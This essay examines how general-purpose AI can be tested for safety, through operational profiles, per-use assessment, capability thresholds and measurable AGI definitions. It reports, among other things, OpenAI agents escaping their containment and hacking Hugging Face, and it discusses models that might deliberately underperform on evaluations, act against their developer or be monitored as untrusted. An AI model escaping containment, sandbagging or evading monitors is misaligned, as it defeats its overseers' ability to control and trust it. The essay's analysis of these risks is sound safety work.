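Suppose a tester wants to show that a model fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the model would pass any one test with probability 0.9999, and would pass *n* independent tests in a row with probability 0.9999ⁿ. To support the claim at 95% confidence, the tester needs enough tests that such a model would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

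0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

The tester therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. As a rule of thumb, the number is three divided by the failure rate. One failure raises the total to about 47,000.

The calculation works only if the tester draws the tests at random from the real operational profile. With the first group's profile, 30,000 requests would include about 300 dose questions. If the model passed them all, the rule of thumb would support a claim that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 100 dose questions, a hundred times weaker than the headline claim. A clinic that asks only about doses would need 30,000 dose questions to make the stronger claim, and a pharmacist would have to check every answer. At two minutes per answer, the checking would take 1,000 hours.

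A company with a popular chatbot can partly make up for the lack of a stated use by sampling its records to see how people use the product. The sample would support a safety claim about the average customer, but not about a clinic whose requests are unusual, or about next year's customers.

Usage records can also be too sparse to determine what share of use each task accounts for. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) therefore gives each share as a range that narrows as records accumulate, and carries the uncertainty into the final claim. This accounts for uncertainty about the shares of known tasks, but no method can estimate failures on a task that nobody has thought of testing.

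Other assumptions are also hard to meet. Zhao warns that 2,000 related responses, for instance from long conversations with the same few users, may contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. Zhao also cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the format of the prompt caused the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023, to vary by up to 76 percentage points. A test result also applies only to the version tested, so an updated model or new hidden instructions may require a fresh assessment.

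### Assessing one use at a time

Khlaaf proposes a risk assessment for each intended use. On this view, a general-purpose model is untestable only when no use is stated, so a hospital that buys one for a single job can assess it for that job.

Zhao gives an invented example of such a claim. A company wants to use a language model to settle billing disputes. It will accept the model only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, such as wrong advice or the disclosure of private account details. The tests suggest a rate of 1.8%, but the upper limit of the estimate is 2.9%, so the company doesn't accept the model. Under the simple calculation above, 119 representative conversations without a serious failure would have been enough. A claim about a single use, with a tolerance suited to its stakes, can be tested with fairly few conversations.

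The remedy has gaps. Assessors have to estimate how likely each hazard is, and Khlaaf admits that this remains an open problem for AI. Engineers design how a model learns without deciding what it learns. With a written domain, assessors know where to look for failures, but they still have to measure them.

People may also use the system outside its domain. Dobbe (2022) describes a 2016 crash in Florida that killed a Tesla driver. The car was steering itself with Tesla's Autopilot feature and did not brake when a truck crossed the highway. Investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing its path. They also found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot in ways that went against Tesla's guidance on how to use it.

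Language models have a similar problem. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models given one specific purpose would refuse requests outside it. None did so reliably, although simple changes to the prompt helped substantially. The test covered models from 2025, so a hospital would need to repeat it on the model it plans to buy. The hospital could also add a separate filter that passes only questions about doses to the model.

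The boundary matters because the safety evidence applies only within it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), which applies operational design domains to AI agents, treats every safety guarantee as void once an agent leaves its domain, even if the agent is physically capable of the task. For example, a robot might be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when hospital rules forbid it, but if it does, the earlier tests no longer show that it is safe.

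### Linking tests of models to tests of uses

Thousands of products may share one model, so assessing every use from scratch would waste a great deal of work. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), who research the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, look for a way to share that work across uses. They call tests of a general model "upstream" and assessment in a particular setting "downstream". They agree with Khlaaf that the setting is essential. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on how hard it can press against a frail resident. In a factory, it may matter more that staff can switch off its autonomy before maintenance.

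Car engineers use the term "safety element out of context" for a part that they assess apart from any particular vehicle. McDermid and colleagues say that such assessments are difficult even for an electric motor. One of them advised on a flat motor that a manufacturer might fit at every wheel, at each front wheel and on the back axle, or only at the rear. Engineers had to consider every arrangement, which is harder than analysing one car. A language model can go into far more products than a motor, and each may use it differently.

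They still think that each kind of work can inform the other. Suppose upstream tests show that a model does badly when conditions differ from those in its training data. A team that wants to use it in a self-driving car can turn this weakness into specific questions. Do French and German road signs differ? Do signs that look alike mean the same thing, and are they the same size, so that the car will detect them at the same distance? The team can't conclude from the upstream finding whether the car is safe, but can use it to make a better list of hazards to check.

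Downstream engineers can also improve upstream work. They know to look for "common mode" failures, in which a system and its backup fail in the same way at the same time. Some developers propose using one AI model to guard another. McDermid and colleagues point out that two models trained on the same data will probably share limitations, so the guard may miss the other model's mistakes.

The setting can also change what an upstream result means. In some tests, attackers get past a model's safeguards in tens of percent of their attempts, while engineers in other industries may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The attackers' success rate could be acceptable in a product where getting past the safeguards lets nobody do harm, even though it looks disastrous next to the engineers' target.

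The York group suggests building a safety case from modules. The developer would supply an argument about the general model, and the company using it would add arguments about the particular purpose and the wider system. This division of labour is sensible, and it removes the need to choose between testing models and testing uses, but it is still a research proposal. McDermid and colleagues call their method for linking the two speculative and say that analysis by hand, the usual practice in safety engineering, cannot keep up with general-purpose AI. The modular approach would also require developers to tell customers how their models fail, which they may not want to do.

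### Processors, medicines and professionals

One objection to requiring a stated use is that people already approve some products for open-ended use. Chipmakers sell processors without knowing which programs they will run. They can test a processor without knowing its use because its specification defines the correct result of every instruction. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium chip divided certain numbers wrongly, which was a fault whatever the calculation was for. Language models have no such specification. Whether "take two tablets" is a correct answer depends on the drug and the patient. Even a correct processor isn't automatically safe, since a carmaker that puts one in a braking system still has to show that the brakes are safe.

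Medicines are a closer comparison, because doctors in many countries may prescribe a drug for conditions other than those regulators approved it for. But the drug needed a stated use to get its first approval, and a trained person who can examine the patient decides on each new use. Anyone can use a chatbot for a new task without consulting an expert. A drug also has the same chemistry whatever it is prescribed for, so much of what researchers learn about side effects in a trial remains useful. A model's record at drafting letters is very weak evidence of how well it answers dose questions.

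Licensed professionals are the best comparison for AGI, because they too do work that nobody can list in advance. A new doctor has taken exams on a small sample of cases and may then treat conditions the exams didn't cover. No medical board requires candidates to handle 30,000 representative cases without an error. Zhao notes that even a driving test does not have to be a statistically representative sample of everyday driving.

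Examiners can rely on a small sample because they have long experience of which human abilities tend to occur together. A doctor who can manage a difficult heart condition can almost certainly read a thermometer. AI systems have a less familiar mix of strengths and weaknesses, so success on a hard task is weaker evidence about an easy one. New doctors also work under supervision for years and can lose their licence. A doctor who is wrong about a drug harms their own patients, but a flaw in a popular model can simultaneously affect every clinic that uses it.

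AI is easier to test than a doctor in one respect, because testers can put the same model through 30,000 cases and repeat the test after every update. The vocational exams that MIRI suggested could make use of this. A model that passed one could earn a licence that begins with a period of supervised work and lapses whenever the company changes the model. The new version would have to pass the same exam to regain it.

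## The case for testing named capabilities instead of AGI

A licence exam of this kind would test whether a model does a job well. In their main reply, safety researchers point to a different sort of test, which checks whether a model could cause a disaster or help someone cause one. They argue that testers can run it without knowing what job the model will do or deciding whether it is AGI.

Google took this position in April 2025, when it responded to Khlaaf's complaint that AGI was too ill-defined to evaluate. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company's risk assessment focuses on "foreseeable long-term capabilities". A capability here means a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks. Testers can give a model tasks that require the ability and count how many it completes.

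Khlaaf doubted that scientists could evaluate AGI, and Google's answer gives no evidence that they can. It shows at most that a safety plan can do without such an evaluation. Whether Google DeepMind's plan does so depends on what the company uses the idea of AGI for in it.

### How Google DeepMind's plan uses the idea of AGI

Shah and colleagues have in mind a machine that matches the top 1% of skilled adults, which is the fourth level on a scale of AGI that Morris and colleagues proposed. They say they chose a level only for illustration. They can't name one level at which all the dangers begin, because different abilities lead to different severe harms. For example, a model might be able to attack a power grid long before it could run a laboratory. A tester who learned that a model had reached the fourth level wouldn't know from that which harms it could cause, and a model well below that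 level might already be able to cause one of them.

The level of capability the researchers assume does affect which dangers they prepare for now. They cover chatbots, AI agents, models that develop concepts people don't easily understand, and AI that does AI research much as human researchers do. They put off superintelligence and "goal drift", in which a model's aims change because of what it learns while in use. If they had assumed a stronger or weaker machine, they would have put off different dangers. So Google's claim that a strict definition is not central is right about the tests, but less so about which dangers to prepare for.

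### Preparing before there is evidence

Shah and colleagues have to make that choice because of what they call the evidence dilemma. They think developers of most technologies should release a product in stages, watch for harm and then fix what went wrong. Rules that come too early can do more harm than good. Their example is the American airline industry, which gained a great deal from deregulation without becoming less safe.

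"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" defines severe harm as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", so it makes no sense to wait for such harm before acting. The paper compares the problem with the Manhattan Project, where scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by theoretical analysis. But people who act early have little evidence to go on, and may spend years on safeguards that turn out to be unworkable or unnecessary.

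The physicists had equations describing how the atmosphere would respond, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of what the next model will be able to do. Shah and colleagues therefore compromise by preparing for a danger only if they can foresee how a model would gain the abilities needed to cause it. They leave other dangers for later and watch for signs that these are becoming plausible.

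Goal drift, one of the postponed dangers, may already need another look. Shah and colleagues put off addressing it partly because models in 2025 were poor at learning new things on the spot. They cited ARC-AGI, a series of tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, and recommended that researchers keep watching the ability to learn this way. Astra's high scores on the much newer ARC-AGI-3 weaken that reason for waiting, though they don't show that its goals drift.

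### From today's models to tomorrow's

The compromise works only if there is some warning before new abilities appear. Shah and colleagues therefore assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. If so, a model that can occasionally do a dangerous task should come before one that can do it reliably, and testing the weaker model gives its developer time to prepare.

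Tests of named capabilities can still work if models sometimes improve suddenly, provided they don't go from complete failure to reliable success in one step. These jumps must also be rare enough for developers to deal with each one, and confined to narrow abilities. For instance, a model that suddenly became excellent at finding software flaws might still be unable to plan an attack.

Part of the evidence for gradual progress comes from the history of technology, where large jumps are rare in fields that many people are working hard to improve. Progress in AI has also looked smooth on broad tests. Models sometimes improve abruptly on narrow tasks, but they almost never go from the level of guessing to above 90% in a single step up in scale.

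Researchers can partly predict a model's strength in advance. One method uses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, when it has learned from a large body of writing but not yet practised particular skills. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that researchers can use this loss to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage (Kaplan, 2026). But a forecast of general strength is only indirect evidence about a particular danger, since two models that predict text equally well may differ in their ability to hack.

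Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that superhuman systems "are inherently unpredictable". If he is right, tests on today's models will be least useful for understanding superhuman systems, the ones people most want to know about. Shah and colleagues partly concede this, saying that their plan doesn't need to work for arbitrarily capable AI and that less predictable progress would require wider safety margins.

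They also make no assumption about how quickly progress will come. AI that does AI research could speed up the research itself, and they use a model from economics to work out what might follow. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed supply of computers. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software, it grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

where *k* is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When λ is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If the difference were 0.2, for example, each doubling would take about 87% as long as the last. A first doubling that took 12 months would lead to a tenth that took less than four.

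Under this assumption, a laboratory that tests its models after every doubling would still see each ability develop in the same number of steps, but would have much less time to act on each result. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate for computer chess that puts λ at 0.83 times β, which would make each doubling slower than the last. In other fields, such as computer vision, the median estimate of λ is larger than β, but the data are too uncertain to show whether λ is really larger. The equation also leaves out the time and computing power that experiments need, so it probably overestimates the speed of progress.

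### One threshold, from harm to safeguard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities, has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity. A model that reaches the lower threshold, High, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the upper one, Critical, also needs safeguards during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level.

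Setting such a threshold starts with imagining a harm. The framework's 2025 text covers events that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that cut off electricity to much of a country for weeks might do either.

Such attacks are difficult now because operators of important systems repair the flaws they know about. An attacker usually has to find a flaw that nobody has reported and write a program that exploits it. Few people can do this against a well-defended target, and it takes them a long time. A model that met the Critical threshold would remove this obstacle. With the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step.

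Testers then need tasks that require this ability. They might install up-to-date software on an isolated network, give the model ordinary hacking tools and record whether it breaks in without help. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI ran further evaluations and concluded in September that Astra met it.

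The pass mark is less definite than the one for bicycle helmets. Shah and colleagues want developers to translate each threshold into a measurable score, but OpenAI describes its threshold in words, so its staff had to judge whether Astra's results matched the description.

OpenAI could still release a model that crossed the threshold, whereas a helmet that fails the federal test can't be sold. It launched Astra two days after the announcement. Crossing the threshold did require stronger safeguards, both to protect against customers who want to use the model for attacks and to monitor the model's own behaviour. The company had also begun to secure its research environments and expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing required.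 A test can therefore show that a model needs safeguards, but not that the safeguards are good enough.

### The argument from inability

If a model stays below a threshold, its developer can make a simpler, four-step argument, which Shah and colleagues call an inability safety case.

1. Every plausible route to the harm requires a certain ability.
2. A model with that ability would reach a certain score on the test.
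3. Testers tried to get the best performance they could from the model, and it stayed below that score.
4. So the model lacks the ability and can't cause the harm.

Testing for a named capability is the best answer to the demand for a stated use. If a model can't write a working exploit, it can't write one whether a hospital, a bank or a school deploys it, so the tester doesn't need to know who will buy it. The tester doesn't need an operational profile either, because the claim covers every possible request. Like driving a nail through a battery, the test checks for one hazard that would be dangerous anywhere.

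The drawback is that testers have to look for the model's best performance instead of its average. Suppose a model produces a working exploit in 1 of every 100 independent attempts. Testers who let it try 50 times have a 61% chance of seeing no success (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). An attacker who lets it try 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Shah and colleagues recognise that attackers may put in far more effort than the company. Testers can partly make up for this by switching off the model's safeguards, giving it better tools and setting the pass mark low enough that even an occasional success counts.

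Shah and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that knowingly acts against its developer. Such a model can't cause severe harm if it lacks the ability to. The third step is more doubtful here, because the model might deliberately do badly on the test.

They warned in April 2025 that inability arguments about misaligned models might soon stop applying. OpenAI can no longer make an inability argument about the misuse of Astra in cyberattacks, so it has to argue that the safeguards will hold. The usual evidence is red teaming, in which people try to get past the safeguards as an attacker would. Shah and colleagues say that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that researchers still need to work out what this implies for overall risk.

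At this point the intended use matters again, because one safeguard in their plan is to restrict a dangerous model to vetted users and particular uses. A company that does this has to write down who may use the model and for what, which is much of what Khlaaf asked for. Testing for named abilities therefore removes the need to state a use only while the model lacks those abilities.

### Laws that do without the word AGI

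Official documents mostly set their scope without mentioning AGI.

| Document | Term | What the term covers |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by about a hundred experts | General-purpose AI | AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model | A model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks |
| EU AI Act, for stricter duties | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | A model with especially powerful capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations |
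| California's SB 53 | Frontier model | A broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations |

An operation here is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, so the last two rows measure how much calculation went into training.

"A wide range of distinct tasks" is hardly more exact than "most cognitive tasks", but it causes less trouble. Any popular chatbot clearly performs a wide range of tasks, so few of the systems lawmakers care about are borderline cases.

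The AI Act uses generality as a criterion, but it also lists high-risk uses, including choosing job applicants and deciding who can get credit, and has special requirements for AI systems intended for them. A developer may have to test a general model for dangerous abilities, while the provider of a hiring system based on that model has to assess that particular use. The Act therefore allows for both Khlaaf's method and Shah and colleagues'.

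California's lawmakers also faced a version of the evidence dilemma. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their own safety frameworks and report serious incidents, so that the government can learn more before it writes stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and a dozen co-authors, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. The report still treats some choices as open, including which companies the rules should cover.

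### A precise line in the wrong place

SB 53's limit of 10²⁶ operations is exact. A developer can add up the calculations used to train a model and check whether the total exceeds it. But in December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer operations than that to train.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. SB 53 counts those stages too. The law requires developers to publish a safety report with each new frontier model, but a Claude model below the law's threshold isn't legally a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic may still be subject to the law as a company. As a commenter notes in reply to the post, Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that the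 largest Claude models exceed the threshold.

Lawmakers used the compute limit as a stand-in for danger because more training had generally produced more capable models, and they could count operations more easily than they could measure abilities. The connection between compute and capability weakens as developers learn to train models more efficiently. If better methods divided the compute needed for a given ability by three each year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and the law would no longer cover it even though it would be just as dangerous.

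The California Legislature partly anticipated this. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), it said that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. But Anthropic is a large company, and some of the models Kaplan described were at the frontier. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, the state's Department of Technology is to advise from 2027 on redefining the bill's scope.

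Another exact line in the same law, SB 53, has caused a similar problem. The law treats loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the environment that contained them and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident didn't meet the law's threshold for a report. The rule is clear, but it leaves out an event that regulators would plainly have wanted to hear about.

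Both cases suggest that a sharper definition would not by itself make AI easier to regulate. The number of operations used to train a model is as precise as the $100 billion in profit that Microsoft and OpenAI once used to define AGI, but neither number measures what a system could do to people. Europe's lawmakers reduced the problem by making their number a presumption. The European Commission can also place a model below 10²⁵ operations in the stricter group if its capabilities justify it. This makes the law less predictable for companies, but it lets regulators act on a dangerous model even if its developer trained it efficiently.

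### Loosely worded thresholds

Critics can make Khlaaf's complaint against capability thresholds too, arguing that researchers have merely replaced one vague word with several. OpenAI's wording doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how strong the protection must be. Shah and colleagues deliberately leave the exact threshold for severe harm open. They say that a self-driving car's crash is not severe and that human extinction is, and that society should decide the cases in between.

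Descriptions of named capabilities can also be vague, but they are easier to test than "AGI". Suppose a threshold is whether a model can break into "many" systems, and two testers disagree about whether "many" means 5 or 20. They can run the same test and agree that the model broke into 12. They will still disagree about whether it crossed the threshold, but each knows what result would convince the other. Two people who disagree about whether the model is AGI may not even agree on which test to run.

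A developer can also allow for vagueness by acting before the evidence is conclusive. OpenAI was already strengthening its safeguards in August, when it knew only that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. Acting early wastes a lot of work if the worry is mistaken, but it makes the exact position of the threshold matter less.

A more serious difficulty is that the company interprets its own words. It pays for the safeguards and earns money from the release, so it has a reason to interpret "many" in its own favor. It can also change the rules. Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, just as Astra approached the top threshold. OpenAI went on to declare that Astra had crossed the threshold, which is evidence against the suspicion that it would change the threshold instead. But customers can't know that it will do the same next time.

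More precise wording would help only a little with that, because a company could rewrite a precise threshold too. Giving the decision to someone else would be more effective. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations, published by California in November 2026, under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Independent testers would still have to decide what "many" means, but they would have less to gain from interpreting it generously.

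### Dangers that nobody has listed

Testing for a list of dangerous abilities protects only against the dangers on the list, and researchers leave some out on purpose. The program that overlooks skin cancer on darker skin would pass every test for hacking or weapons, because its fault is that it does an ordinary job badly. Shah and colleagues leave such mistakes to standard safety engineering, which is reasonable if somebody does that engineering for each use. A company that reports only that its model is below every threshold has not shown that a clinic can rely on the model.

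Other dangers are missing because nobody has thought of them. Shah and colleagues answer that new abilities should appear gradually, and that if a company overlooks one, its many users will probably discover it. This probably works for an ability that starts out weak. But relying on users fits poorly with their own view that we should not wait and see when the harm is severe, because the users who discover a dangerous ability may include people who want to use it. Their answer therefore depends heavily on progress coming without large jumps.

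A developer can also set limits that aren't tied to a specific danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could become much better at hacking in that stage while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

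Some safeguards can prevent harm even from abilities nobody has tested for. Shah and colleagues, for example, suggest that developers treat a model like an employee they don't trust, giving it access only to what it needs, recording what it does and checking anything suspicious. These precautions are most useful while the model runs on the developer's own computers, and much less useful if someone steals it.

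Thresholds also depend on a dangerous ability showing up in a single model from a large developer. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it might come from several components working together, each harmless on its own and easy to copy. Safeguards on one component would then achieve little, because an attacker could build a replacement without them. Testers would also have to examine combinations, and there are soon too many to cover. Twenty components can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

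## The case for giving AGI a measurable definition

Other researchers answer the critics by supplying the definition they say is missing. If AGI is defined by a score, people can check whether a system has reached it, and evidence can support or refute an announcement that "the AGI era" has begun.

### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published the most ambitious of these definitions in 2007. They condensed about 70 existing definitions of intelligence into one, which Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, quote: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter then turned the phrase into a formula for the "universal intelligence" of an agent π:

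Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π) is the agent's score.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that the agent acts in and gets rewards from, such as a maze or a game of chess.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
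- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

An agent that gets the full reward in an environment with a 10-bit program adds 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, to its score. The same success in an environment with a 20-bit program adds only about 0.000001.

Nobody can compute the score, because no program can work out K for every environment. If one could, somebody could use it to write a second program that searches through the environments until it finds one whose K is over a billion bits, and then simulates it. If this second program were only a million bits long, it would simulate in a million bits an environment that, by the definition of K, needs more than a billion. That is a contradiction, so the program for working out K can't exist.

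Researchers can approximate the formula with a sample of simple environments, but a hospital would learn very little from the result. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, about as much information as 125 typed characters, has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A hospital ward would take far more bits, so a system could fail completely there and lose almost nothing from its score. K also depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments and count heavily. Although the formula covers every task, someone still has to choose the language, and that choice affects how much each task counts.

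### Levels of performance and efficiency of learning

Morris and colleagues' 2023 scale is much easier to apply. It separates how well a system performs from the range of tasks it can do, so a chess program can be superhuman without being general. For general systems, the levels above "no AI" are as follows.

| Level | Performance on a wide range of non-physical tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
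| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues put the leading language models of the time at the first level. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that Morris and colleagues thought the second level matched most earlier ideas of AGI. A tester can use the scale to know what score to look for, but Morris and colleagues did not supply the set of tasks.

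François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in 2019 to measuring intelligence by performance. Developers can raise a program's performance by giving it more training data, so a program that has practised on millions of games may beat a person who has played a few hundred, even though the person learned far more from each game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, builds on this by defining AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

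These definitions can classify the same machine differently. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the performance-based family. People who accept a measurable definition can use it to settle their disputes, but choosing a definition involves value judgements as well as evidence.

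### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

The most detailed attempt at a measurable definition is *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper borrows from psychometrics, the science of testing people's mental abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of such tests, divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. The paper adapts ten of the broad abilities to AI and gives each 10% of the total score.

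| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
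| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier that day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Multiply 9 × 10 × 11 quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability has its own marking scheme. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is marked with up to four points for induction, two each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and adapting to feedback. GPT-5 got its seven points from full marks for deduction, understanding beliefs and planning, and half marks for induction. It got no points for adapting to feedback.

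Examiners mark the answers by hand. The battery specifies tasks instead of a fixed list of questions, so examiners can write new questions and check whether a model still succeeds when the wording changes. This reduces the risk that a developer has trained the model on the test. It also means that two examiners may give the same model different scores, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave readers to decide whether an examiner's judgement is reasonable.

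They warn that products can hide a missing ability. A chatbot that can't store new memories can reread a long record of earlier conversations each time it answers. This works for a while, but it takes a lot of computation and fails on work that builds up over weeks. Similarly, a search engine can make up for a model's unreliable recall. A product might score well on a test because of such workarounds, and a hospital might reasonably accept this as long as they kept working in its own conditions.

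The scores are also old. By December 2026, GPT-5 was more than a year old and OpenAI had released Astra, so 57% shouldn't be taken as the level AI has reached.

### What an average hides

A reader can't tell from a total of 57% that one of the ten abilities is absent. Adding the ten scores is equivalent to taking their arithmetic mean, so a strength in one ability makes up for a weakness in another. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the scores' product, falls much more when one score is low. The table compares the two means for four invented systems.

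| Scores on the ten abilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 90% | 90% |
| 100% on nine, 10% on memory storage | 91% | 79% |
| 100% on nine, 1% on memory storage | 90.1% | 63% |
| 100% on nine, 0% on memory storage | 90% | 0% |

These systems have nearly the same arithmetic mean, even though the last would forget every patient by the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

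The geometric mean has the opposite fault. Moving from 0% to 1% on a single ability raises the last system's result from 0% to 63%, far out of proportion to the improvement. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because it scored nothing on memory storage. A score of 30% there would have raised its geometric mean to about 54%, but its arithmetic mean only from 57% to 60%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise. The arithmetic and geometric means both belong to a family of averages:

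M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores on the ten abilities. When p is 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which weak scores pull down even more. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of p between −1 and 1 and averages the results. GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%.

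The compromise still depends on some arbitrary choices. Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of zero. Using one billionth would have halved that figure. Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic than the arithmetic mean because it is closer to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. But agreement with one reasoning test is weak evidence for a measure that is also meant to cover memory and hearing.

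Averages can also hide where a system fails. Dhar and colleagues note that two systems may have the same mean score even though one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They recommend looking at how success changes with difficulty. A buyer would want to know if a system fails on easy tasks, since staff are unlikely to double-check those answers.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores rose

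ARC-AGI-3 puts Chollet's definition into practice with unfamiliar games. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and offers a few controls. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and recognisable objects, so players need only basic ideas such as shape, gravity and the fact that objects persist. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them solved completely.

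The score depends on how many actions a player needs:

score for a level = (*h* ÷ *a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions a fairly good human player took and *a* is the number the AI took. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A small cap on the ratio stops an AI from making up for failures with one lucky shortcut, and later levels count for more. A score near zero can therefore mean that an AI solved some levels very wastefully, as well as that it solved none.

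| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.50% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize, which also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the 100% figure, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% figure in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

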